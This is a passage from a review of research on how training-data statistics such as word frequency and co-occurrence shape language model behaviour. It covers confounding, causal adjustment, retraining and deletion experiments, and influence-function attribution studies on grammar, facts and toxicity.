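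The model predicted a segment better when its nearest neighbours were denser, but slightly worse, with a lot of noise, when the random sample was denser. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a text fairly close to random other texts is not especially close to any particular text. Combining the two parts does not help, because the nearest neighbours are only 1,000 segments out of 3.5 billion, so they have a weight of about 0.0000003 and the random part dominates the result. The useful statistic here comes from a set of passages small enough to list, which makes it closer to document-level attribution than to a property of the whole corpus.

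For text from outside the corpus, the correlations were weaker and less consistent. The density of the nearest neighbours was not correlated with how well the model predicted the wording of MMLU questions, but it was weakly correlated with how well the model predicted the correct answers. For questions from OpenOrca, another collection, the reverse was true. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also removed one subject area at a time from the fine-tuning data. The density around that subject's test questions fell as expected, but accuracy changed little and in no consistent direction. Oddly, removing the mathematics questions had an unusually large effect on biology.

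### When a model learns to translate a word

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, report one of the weakest correlations with corpus counts. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 37 billion tokens in nine languages, saved 200 versions during training, and tested each on translating single words. For every word pair the model ever translated correctly, excluding words spelled the same in both languages, they recorded the training step at which it first did so. They then counted how often the training data up to that step contained the word, its translation, and the two within 150 characters of each other.

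Together, the three counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when a translation first appeared. The frequency of the original word accounted for 45.1% of that explained variation, co-occurrence for 37.3%, and the frequency of the translation for 17.6%. Co-occurrence therefore explained about 3% of the total variation.

One possible reason is that the model learns a general way of translating. Only 0.24% to 1.61% of sentences, depending on the languages, had a translation elsewhere in the data. Yet about halfway through training, the model's middle layers had largely developed a way to link words that share no tokens. The model could then become able to translate many words at around the same time, however often each one appeared.

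The analysis would also miss the simplest effect of frequency. Suppose a word must appear 1,000 times in training before the model can translate it. A word that appears 100 times per 1,000 steps reaches that count at step 10,000, and a word that appears ten times per 1,000 steps reaches it at step 100,000. Frequency fully determines the timing, but both words have a count of 1,000 when the model first translates them, so the counts explain none of the difference in timing. Using each word's rate of occurrence would avoid this problem. The moment of success is also noisy, because the model often got a word right once and then wrong again later. The 8.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that frequency is unimportant.

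### Two meanings of "may" and "must"

How much frequency matters can also depend on what other information the model has. The sentence "Alex must be at school" can express an obligation or a conclusion about where Alex is. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models distinguish these senses and whether they do better on the more frequent one. In corpora of mostly written American English, "may" expresses possibility in 83% of cases and permission or a similar meaning in the rest, while "must" expresses obligation or a similar meaning in 84%.

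For each sense, the model's internal representations of the verb were averaged across example sentences. Each new sentence was then assigned to the sense with the closer average. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model and test | "May", common sense | "May", rare sense | "Must", common sense | "Must", rare sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentence alone | 99% | 26% | 99% | 8% |
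| Pythia 6.9B, sentence alone | 99% | 27% | 98% | 19% |
| RoBERTa, sentence alone | 99% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-2, with context | 95% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Pythia 6.9B, with context | 100% | 90% | 93% | 93% |

GPT-2 and Pythia strongly favoured the common meaning when given only the sentence, but showed almost no such preference when an earlier sentence made the meaning clear. The two tests differed in their sentences as well as in context. RoBERTa showed little bias even without context. Unlike the other two, it also reads the words after the verb, and Başar and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "must be" help it.

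The pattern did not hold in other tests. In speech to young children, unlike in writing, "may" mostly expresses permission and "must" mostly expresses a conclusion. Two small models trained only on such speech did not show this reversed bias, perhaps because their training data, about five million words, contained too few examples. Two equally small models trained on Wikipedia did not consistently favour the senses that are common in writing. GPT-2 recognised only 27% of the possibility uses of "may" in conversations with children, although that test had just 16 examples. Nobody counted the senses in any model's training data, which would require labelling many sentences, so Başar and colleagues had to assume that the proportions resembled those in other corpora.

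### Confounding

Frequency and accuracy can rise together without either affecting the other if a third factor, called a confounder, influences both. Kandpal and colleagues found an example in their data. Accuracy rose with the number of documents that mention a question's subject, such as Dante, whether or not they mention the answer. But every document that mentions both Dante and the answer, Florence, also adds to the count for Dante. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the subject's count no longer correlated with accuracy.

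For example, suppose half of all questions have a high co-occurrence count, and the model gets 60% of those right and 20% of the others. The subject is common in 80% of the questions with high co-occurrence and in 20% of the rest, but how common it is has no effect of its own on accuracy. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% for common subjects and 28% for rare ones. The 24-point difference comes entirely from co-occurrence.

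Difficulty could be another confounder, if questions about rare facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human answers and found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But these people had the necessary text in front of them, so the comparison shows only that the questions were not harder to understand. The facts might still be harder to learn.

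### Estimating causal effects without retraining

If researchers have measured the confounder, they can adjust for it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied a standard formula for this, known as back-door adjustment:

P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*) P(*Z* = *z*)

The sum runs over all values *z* of the confounder *Z*, and "do(*X*)" means setting *X* by intervention rather than observing it. In the example above, *Z* is co-occurrence, and each of its two levels covers half the questions. For common subjects the formula gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. It gives 40% for rare subjects too, so the apparent effect disappears.

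Elazar and colleagues studied 32 models that fill in a blank in a sentence, most of them versions of BERT. They tested whether the models choose the word that occurs most often with the subject, regardless of what the sentence means. Some prompts had the form "Paris is not the capital of ___", where "France" is wrong even though it is the word that occurs most often with "Paris". For each subject and prompt, they compared the word that occurs most often with the subject to the next most frequent one, adjusting for the co-occurrence count, which they grouped into five bands.

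Elazar and colleagues estimated that BERT-base was 18.5 percentage points more likely to choose a word if it was the word that most often appeared with the subject. The average effect was 17.8 points across 25 copies retrained with different random seeds, and close to zero for untrained models. The presence of the exact completed sentence in the corpus had an effect of only 3 points on BERT-base. If these estimates are right, a corpus-wide count influenced BERT-base more than a sentence that verbatim matching would find. But the two effects were nearly equal for RoBERTa, which Elazar and colleagues retrained on the same text, at 5.8 and 5.4 points. The effect of co-occurrence also varied between kinds of fact, from 58 points for a product's manufacturer to zero for a person's occupation.

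The estimates depend on a diagram of how the variables influence each other, which Elazar and colleagues drew from their own understanding of the problem. They also had to assume that they had measured every factor that affects both the count and the prediction, which no data can confirm. They may have missed the number of sentences that state the fact. "Paris" and "France" occur together partly because many sentences say that one is the capital of the other. A model that learned from those sentences but ignored the word "not" would also answer "France", and the analysis would attribute that answer to co-occurrence. The bands are also so broad that the adjustment treats very different counts as equal. "Paris" occurs with "France" in 31,535 sentences and with "Germany" in 3,042, but both counts fall in the top band.

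Retraining on changed data avoids these assumptions. Elazar and colleagues considered it highly impractical for large models, but Kandpal and colleagues did it once, with a model of 4.8 billion parameters. They sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document from C4, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that had lost many documents, and about equally poor on questions that had lost only a few. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but this can't easily explain why the drop in accuracy was concentrated in the questions with many documents. The experiment shows that the deleted documents together caused many of the first model's correct answers. It doesn't show how accuracy would change if a question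 lost only half of its relevant documents, because every question lost all of them.

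## Experiments that change corpus statistics and retrain

Researchers can test whether a count causes a behaviour by changing the count, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour changes. Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document that linked a question to its answer. Other experiments raise, lower or equalise frequencies.

In the toy corpus this would be easy, because replacing "blue" with "green" in some documents leaves every other word unchanged. Web pages are harder. A page that mentions Brazil may be about football or coffee, so adding pages to raise the count for Brazil also adds text about football and coffee. If the behaviour then changes, either the count or the new subject matter could be the cause.

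### France or Brazil?

Chan and colleagues asked language models which of two countries is larger, for example France or Brazil. Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres, about 15 times the area of France, but OLMo 2's pretraining corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times. A model that picks the more frequently mentioned country therefore answers "France", whichever country the question names first. A model that always picks the first country named changes its answer when the order is reversed. A model that compares the countries' areas correctly answers "Brazil" in either order.

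To watch these strategies develop, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters. They trained each one on about a billion tokens, for two passes, and tested it every 200 steps. Models this small don't learn the areas of countries from web text, so the researchers added artificial sentences of the form "among the two countries A and B, the larger country is", completed with the right name. The test questions used the same wording.

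With a suitable amount of this task data, the models went through three phases. At first they mostly picked the name they had seen more often. Then they favoured either the first or the last name in the question. Finally, they began to pick the larger country.

### Detecting a strategy by regression

A single answer can't reveal which strategy produced it, so Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a model's answers for all pairs of countries at each test:

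P(model picks the first country) = σ(*a* + *b* log(count₁/count₂) + *c* log(area₁/area₂))

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and the counts cover only the text the model has read so far. The regression predicts the model's choice, right or wrong. For France and Brazil, with logarithms to base 10, the count term is log(211.5/67.3) = 0.50 and the area term is log(0.55/8.51) = −1.19. Swapping the names flips the sign of both terms but leaves *a* unchanged. Because every pair appears in both orders, *a* measures only a preference for one position.

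They then removed one term at a time, refitted the regression and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy it lost. If a model always picks the first name, for instance, *a* alone predicts every answer, and without it the regression does no better than chance. The term whose removal lowers accuracy the most defines the current phase. Chan and colleagues also tried other candidates, including co-occurrence counts and the countries' populations, but these three terms gave the best fit.

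The scores understate how much the model's answers depend on both count and area. Large countries tend to be mentioned often (the correlation between the two logarithms is 0.62), so the two terms carry some of the same information, and removing either has little effect because the other can partly replace it.

### How much task data the model needs

Chan and colleagues set the share of task data to 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The frequency phase was practically the same in all four cases, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. Since it appeared even with no task data, ordinary web text is enough to produce it.

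The later phases did depend on the task data. At 0% and 0.01%, the models settled into picking by position and never learned the task. At 0.1%, the position phase was shorter, and the correct strategy appeared at around step 2,500. At 1%, it appeared within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase.

At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, the 0.01% share is about 5,000 sentences, far fewer than the 23,220 possible pairs of countries, and the 0.1% share is about 50,000. Removing one of those 50,000 sentences would presumably make no measurable difference, but removing nine-tenths of them eliminates the ability.

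To test whether the model had memorised the pairs, Chan and colleagues withheld a random 20% of them from the task data at the 1% share. The correct strategy still emerged on the withheld pairs, to a similar degree, which rules out memorising each comparison. But every country still appeared in about 170 other pairs, so the model could have learned a ranking by size from the task sentences alone, without learning any areas.

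### Evening out the names

In ordinary text, a few names are very common and most are rare, a pattern called a Zipfian distribution. Chan and colleagues compared this with a uniform distribution, in which all countries are mentioned about equally often. They changed the web text and the task sentences separately, keeping the task data at 0.1%.

| Web text | Task sentences | Most frequent country ÷ least frequent | Frequency phase |
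|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian | Zipfian | 6,800 | Strong |
| Zipfian | Uniform | 320 | Strong |
| Uniform | Zipfian | 65 | Much weaker |
| Uniform | Uniform | 11 | Nearly absent |

The correct strategy showed the opposite pattern: it appeared earliest and grew strongest when both kinds of text were uniform, and was weakest when both were Zipfian. Results were similar for questions about which country has the larger economy. With Zipfian text, a slight frequency preference remained at the end of training, since models were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name.

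This experiment changed the documents as well as the counts. To even out the web text, Chan and colleagues had to select different passages, which could mean, for example, fewer about United States politics and more about fruit in Madagascar. They acknowledge that this change in subject matter could have affected the results.

A third task, about which of two people was born later, gives cleaner evidence. The frequency phase was strong when the task sentences were Zipfian and weaker when they were uniform. The sentences all follow one template, so changing their distribution affected which names occurred and how often, but not the subject matter. Chan and colleagues suggest that the task sentences mattered more here because web text rarely mentions most of these people. In their sample, mentions per person ranged from 0 to 9,598.

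### The same phases in larger models

Nobody has retrained a large model on evened-out names. Chan and colleagues applied their regression to saved versions of four OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which had trained on natural text without added task sentences. In all four, the frequency phase came before the position phase. The 13-billion-parameter model began to answer correctly after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion, while the two smaller models never did.

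For the largest model, the test was extended to nine comparisons, such as the populations of US states and the box-office takings of films. Each had two versions, one asking for the larger item in a pair and one asking for the smaller. After 9 billion tokens, choosing the more common name was the leading strategy in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more common name is usually wrong in those versions, so the early preference for common names can't be partial knowledge of the answers. At one point in the position phase, the model picked the second-named person as the one born later in 72.5% of pairs, whichever order the names came in.

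The small-model experiments therefore predicted the order of the phases correctly. They could not predict which large models would learn the task, since a model with 163 million parameters learned it from concentrated examples while one with 7 billion failed to learn it from web text. The OLMo 2 results are also purely observational. They are consistent with the small-model experiments, but only those experiments provide causal evidence that name frequencies produce the first phase.

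### Shuffled words and bursty images

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence of a corpus and trained RoBERTa on the result. Shuffling destroys word order but preserves every word count and every co-occurrence within a sentence. After fine-tuning on ordinary sentences, the models did nearly as well on many standard tests of language understanding as models pretrained on unshuffled text. Sinha and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

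However, the shuffling did not remove all information about word order. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* that whole words were shuffled before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a long word stayed in order and gave the model some information about position. Even when they shuffled the tokens instead, the models retained traces of word order, because the length of a sentence is related to the words it contains. Fine-tuning on normal sentences could also have taught the models some word order.

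Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters. Some sequences were bursty, meaning that the same character appeared several times, much as a name recurs within one news story and then disappears for weeks. With more burstiness in the training data, the models learned to rely more on the labels in the prompt and less on labels recalled from training. Because the researchers assembled every sequence themselves, they could change burstiness and frequency while using the same images.

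Their frequency result complicates the case for evening out a corpus. When all characters were equally common, models tended to acquire either in-context learning or recall, but with a Zipfian distribution they could acquire both. The country experiments suggest that uniform frequencies help a model learn comparisons, but the same change might weaken other abilities. Singh, Chan and colleagues later reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that in-context learning often appeared and then faded as training continued. Neither result shows how a language model trained on web text would respond, because labelled characters lack most of the structure of language.

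### Raising and lowering the frequency of a verb form

English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books", even though "gave the library the books" is fine. Children learn this although adults rarely correct them. One proposed explanation, preemption, is that people keep hearing "donate" with "to" where the other form would have worked, and infer that the other form is wrong. A rival explanation, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any established form makes people reluctant to use it in a new one. Both depend on frequency, but preemption depends specifically on the frequency of the competing form.

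Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested preemption by fine-tuning the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on sentences with altered frequencies. For each verb, they measured how much higher surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of probability) was for the unusual form than for the usual one, in bits per word. Before fine-tuning, this gap was about 0.9 bits.

For ten verbs, making the usual form three times as frequent widened the gap by 0.73 bits. Making the two forms equally frequent narrowed it by 0.43 bits, and making the unusual form three times as frequent narrowed it by 0.29 bits. The gap hardly changed for ten control verbs. Each condition used 5,000 sentences generated from templates, so the differences in subject matter should be small.

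If only the ratio between the two forms mattered, tripling one should have an equal and opposite effect to tripling the other. The actual effects were 0.73 and 0.29. Guo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an established form is especially able to suppress its competitor. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-2 had already learned from its pretraining that the usual form dominates, so one change reinforced what it had learned while the other went against it.

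Tripling the frequency of a verb's rarer form narrowed the gap less than making the two forms equally frequent, which is also odd on either reading. If the two forms occur in a ratio of 2 to 1, tripling the rarer one makes the ratio 2 to 3, which goes beyond equality and so should have narrowed the gap more.

### Removing the competing form from the start

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, raise two objections to this experiment. First, fine-tuning starts from a model that already has its preferences, so it can't show how the model acquired them. Second, the gap also depends on the usual form, so it can grow without the unusual form becoming less probable. For example, if fine-tuning lowers the usual sentence's surprise from 5 bits per word to 4.3 and leaves the unusual sentence's at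 6, the gap grows from 1 to 1.7.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained 115-million-parameter models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. They studied six verbs that normally take no object, such as "laugh". For this verb, the error would be "Tommy laughed me", and the competing form is "Tommy made me laugh". They removed all 99 sentences in which somebody makes somebody laugh from one version of the corpus, and 99 other uses of "laugh" from another. The verb was equally frequent in both versions, and almost all of the text was identical, so this comparison isolates the effect of the competing form far better than exchanging whole documents would.

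Preemption predicts that "Tommy laughed me" should become more probable when the competing form, "made me laugh", is removed from the training data. For most of the six verbs, the error became less probable. Wang and colleagues think the models treat the two patterns as related because verbs such as "boil" occur in both (one can boil the water or get the water to boil). On this view, training on "made me laugh" makes "laughed me" slightly more probable. They found a weak effect in the direction of preemption only when they removed the competing form for all verbs at once, a total of 7,452 sentences.

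When Wang and colleagues scored their models with the gap that Guo and colleagues had used, three of the six verbs appeared to show preemption after all. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from the choice of measure. However, Wang and colleagues did not test "donate" and similar verbs, and for some of the verbs they did test, the change to the corpus was tiny. For "smile", only 15 sentences contained the competing form.

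### Invented words

A third study, *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026), changed no training data and instead tested whether finished models extend preemption to words they have never seen. English speakers avoid "the asleep cat" in favour of "the cat that was asleep", while "the sleeping cat" is fine. GPT-5.4 put adjectives such as "asleep" before the noun in 22.5% of cases, and their synonyms in 95%. It did not show this avoidance with invented words, putting those like "asneld", which resemble "asleep", before the noun in 75% of cases and those like "blelming" in 65%. In an earlier experiment, people put invented words that resembled "asleep" before the noun less often than other invented words (62% against 88%).

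Bonial and colleagues conclude that models do not preempt the way people do. This need not contradict the fine-tuning result. A model that had learned the restriction separately for each familiar word would have no basis for applying it to an invented word like "asneld", which has no frequencies to learn from. The models failed to apply the restriction to a whole class of words, even though they could identify the class almost perfectly when asked.

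The results for verbs were less clear. Bonial and colleagues used context to show that an invented verb meant either giving or transporting something, then offered both forms. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini avoided "brulmed her sister the document" somewhat more when "brulm" meant transporting, but most of the other models showed little or no such difference. Bonial and colleagues do not count this case as preemption proper, because the verb's meaning might explain the restriction without appealing to missing forms.

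### Facts that lose their co-occurrences

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested the link between facts and co-occurrence on real pretraining data. Using OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they identified facts that a model first answered correctly at the end of a particular stretch of 150 or 500 steps early in training. They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both names in a fact, such as France and Paris, and retrained the model from the start of the stretch. The replacements were unrelated documents, nearly always of exactly the same length.

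Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned *either* name stopped the model from learning these facts. This second change replaced between 17% and 44% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the failure.

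Co-occurrence in the latest stretch of training was therefore only part of the cause. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may also have used co-occurrences from earlier data, or connected the two names through a chain of other documents. Because the model had already trained on unaltered text for at least 1,500 steps, the experiment measures the effect of only the most recent co-occurrences. Many of the removed documents also contained both names without stating the fact.

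Nadkarni and colleagues also tried the reverse change. When they moved documents with the right co-occurrences from the next stretch of training data into the earlier one, the model learned more of the facts early, though not all of them.

Their cleanest experiment, on gender bias, changed the proportion of male and female pronouns while keeping the subject matter the same. The models were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for a profession. In documents that mentioned such a profession, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the pronouns that fitted the stereotype with those of the other gender and left the rest of the text unchanged. This altered less than 1% of the tokens. The bias shrank in both models, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions, though each test used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences.

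### Training without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names throughout the whole pretraining corpus with numbered placeholders. A person might be PERSON184 throughout one document and have a different number in the next, so the model could follow a person within a document but could not connect facts about them across documents. The program that replaced the names missed an estimated 10–13% of them.

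One of their models, with 1.7 billion parameters, answered only 3.9% of a set of factual questions from memory, compared with 34.7% for a model trained on the original text. When the prompt contained the necessary information, it did better than that model, scoring 59.8% against 55.9% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

The collapse in recall is weaker evidence about co-occurrence than it appears. Cohen and colleagues describe replacing the names in test questions as well, and a model could hardly answer from memory where PERSON12 was born, because the question doesn't identify anybody. The intervention also removed every mention of a name along with its co-occurrences, so it can't separate the effect of name frequency from that of co-occurrence. Separating them would require keeping each name as frequent as before and changing only which names appear together. The better results with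 text in the prompt are more informative, because random token masking and other disturbances to the corpus brought only marginal improvements.

Other work has found that co-occurrence and factual knowledge do not always match. According to *Under the Influence*, Christoph and colleagues (2025) observed models recalling facts for which they could find no co-occurrence in the training data. They attributed this to guesses based on common answers and to transfer from related facts. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) showed that a model may also learn that two names go together without learning the fact that connects them.

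Many questions, such as what herpetologists study, contain no pair of names to count. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues used text search to choose which documents to replace, up to 1,000 per question. On a set of science questions, replacing the documents chosen by BM25 lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%. Replacing those chosen by similarity of meaning lowered it only to 59.4%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 25%, so neither method found everything the model had learned from.

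## Experiments that delete the data attribution scores select

Text search chooses documents by their words, without using the model. Influence functions take the model into account, so deleting the documents they rank highest and retraining should weaken a behaviour more than deleting the documents text search finds. This experiment tests the scores and shows how much text the behaviour depends on and what that text has in common.

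Deleting any large part of a corpus can make a model slightly worse. Researchers therefore also delete a random set of the same size and compare the two losses to measure how much the scores improve on random selection.

### Learning a pattern from sentences that lack it

Grammar suits these experiments because a program can find most sentences with a given construction. The usual test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

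The first experiments of this type used no influence scores. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) took a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words, deleted the sentences that contained a certain pattern, and retrained, one pattern at a time. Accuracy generally fell only modestly, so the models must have learned much of each pattern from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the pattern. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) deleted phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural. Their models still learned to accept such phrases, because related constructions remained in the corpus.

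In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences with invented words to the training text. The models learned the tested pattern from sentences that showed it directly, but not from sentences that gave only indirect evidence of it. Perhaps models can learn a construction made of familiar words from indirect evidence more easily than they can learn the properties of one new word.

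Filtering a corpus shows that indirect evidence exists but not which sentences provide it. Misra and Mahowald could test only the candidates they had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues used influence functions to search for the sentences that provide this evidence. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns.

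Because accuracy changes only in jumps, Dai and colleagues used the margin between the two sentences of a pair:

*m* = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

They measured influence on the penalty −log σ(*m*), where *m* is the margin and σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). The gradient of this penalty is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −σ(−*m*). The size of this factor is 0.5 for an undecided pair (*m* = 0) and only 0.007 for a confident one (*m* = 5). The scores therefore mainly reflect sentences that could change the model's weak preferences.

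For each pattern, they set aside all sentences that contained it and deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from the same starting parameters. In the control runs, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

Deleting the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones for all 15 patterns and all five models. The extra loss, averaged over the models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Compared with the full model, deleting a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting another pattern's lowered it by 0.3 points.

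Many of the selected sentences contain part of the pattern. One pattern concerns reflexive pronouns whose subject includes a distracting noun, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One sentence selected for it, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive but no relative clause. For the 11 patterns where a comparison was possible, the selected sentences met the pattern's structural conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as random ones, with a median of 4.7. Shared vocabulary explains much less, since deleting sentences chosen by BM25 did less damage.

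When Dai and colleagues ranked the whole corpus, sentences with the pattern itself made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000, with a median of 5.7%. These shares are low partly because the corpus has fewer than 60,000 such sentences for ten of the 15 patterns. Sentences with the pattern were still more common near the top of the ranking than in the corpus as a whole.

For the other five patterns, deleting 60,000 direct examples did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence. But this comparison favours the indirect evidence, because the direct examples were chosen at random and the indirect ones had the highest scores.

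The largest losses were generally on patterns that the models had barely learned. For example, the full models were right only 31% of the time on the use of "ever" in direct questions ("Should Monica ever grin?"). In such cases, the deletion may have changed how the models react to the test's sentence templates without removing any knowledge of grammar. The filters may also have missed some direct examples, since nobody checked a sample by hand.

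Even if the scores are right about the group, they don't single out any sentence in it. Dividing a loss of 12 points evenly among 60,000 sentences gives 0.0002 points each. With about 1,200 test pairs per pattern, one changed answer moves the result by about 0.08 points, 400 times as much, so the test could hardly detect the deletion of one typical sentence.

### Whether the scores find text known to matter

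In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues instead delete text with a known property and then check whether influence scores would have found it.

The researchers split the corpus into the text that shows the property and the rest. They train one model on everything and another only on the rest, then keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. The deleted text seems to be why the first model answers these questions correctly, so a good attribution method should rank it highly.

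To remove the influence of whatever the correct and incorrect sentences have in common, Sindlinger and colleagues rank each training sentence *z* by a difference:

contrast(*z*) = influence of *z* on the correct sentence − influence of *z* on the incorrect one

They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four grammatical patterns that they expected to depend on specific examples. With the two largest corpora, deleting those examples lowered accuracy to the level of guessing or below for three of the four. For instance, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which need a negative context ("I'm not playing anymore"), fell from 86% to 54%. This drop is much larger than the modest ones Patil and colleagues found, probably in part because of the choice of patterns.

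The next table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best influence method in each case. The methods were gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction).

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
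| Words that need a negative context | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

Reflexive pronouns are easy for BM25 because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the pronoun, which a word search can look for directly. Influence functions also found many sentences that shared only part of the pattern. For example, text like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself". Such sentences count as errors under the table's strict standard, but the deletions by Dai and colleagues show that they can matter.

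The contrast also requires an incorrect sentence, which someone investigating a real output may not have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there", "which" questions and facts, but not for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negative context.

### Facts and the sentences that mention them

Sindlinger and colleagues applied the same procedure to facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They considered only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the training corpus, which left 601 facts in the mixed corpus and 3,221 in Wikipedia. For each fact the full model had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both names. They also deleted sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name had 30,000 or more mentions.

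Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points on the mixed corpus, from 18.8%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5%. It would be easy to conclude that the deleted sentences hardly mattered, but these small drops hide much larger changes in both directions:

| | Mixed corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the full model knew | About 113 | About 660 |
| Of these, lost after deletion | 52 | 261 |
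| Newly correct after deletion | About 30 | About 158 |

The model trained without the sentences failed on 40% to 46% of the facts that the full model answered correctly. It also got some facts right that the full model had missed, because the deletions weakened wrong answers too. For example, a model trained on few mentions of Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so "Prague" can become its top answer. Chance probably also contributed, since each corpus had only one pair of training runs and the two runs used different data orders.

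Most of the highest-ranked sentences for the lost facts did not state the fact. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten named only one of the fact's two entities and 19% named both, partly because sentences with one name are far more common in the corpus. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, partly overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A few sentences expressed the right relation for the wrong country or contained only words such as "capital of".

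The sentences that mention only one name may not all be errors. Nadkarni and colleagues stopped OLMo 2 from learning facts only when they removed every document that mentioned either name. Sentences about Warsaw that never mention Poland might therefore help a model learn which country Warsaw is in. The deletions here can't test this, because whenever a name was rare enough, they removed the sentences with one name along with those that had both.

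### Toxic documents and toxic tokens

Most attribution methods score whole documents, which may contain thousands of words, rather than single sentences like the one about Warsaw. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the relevant text makes up only a small part of a document. They wanted to make a model less likely to produce toxic language, such as insults and threats.

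They trained the Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and averaged the query gradients of many toxic completions. Then they ranked the training documents by their influence on this average, deleted the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but it also raised perplexity by 21%. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so a higher value means worse predictions.)

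A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so harmless text can obscure the effect of a short insult. Suppose a document has 10 toxic tokens that score 5 each, for a total of 50, and 990 other tokens with random scores that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If these random scores are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 31, so many harmless documents will outrank some toxic ones. Deleting a toxic document also removes its 990 useful tokens.

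Coalson and colleagues therefore scored each token separately. They also subtracted the average gradient of harmless completions, so that common words such as "the" would no longer rank highly. They selected tokens from the top 1% of scores, together with the neighbouring tokens, starting with the documents that had the most and highest-scoring ones. They stopped at 2% of the corpus. Instead of deleting these tokens, they trained the model to avoid them:

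penalty = −Σ log P(other tokens) + λ Σ log P(selected tokens)

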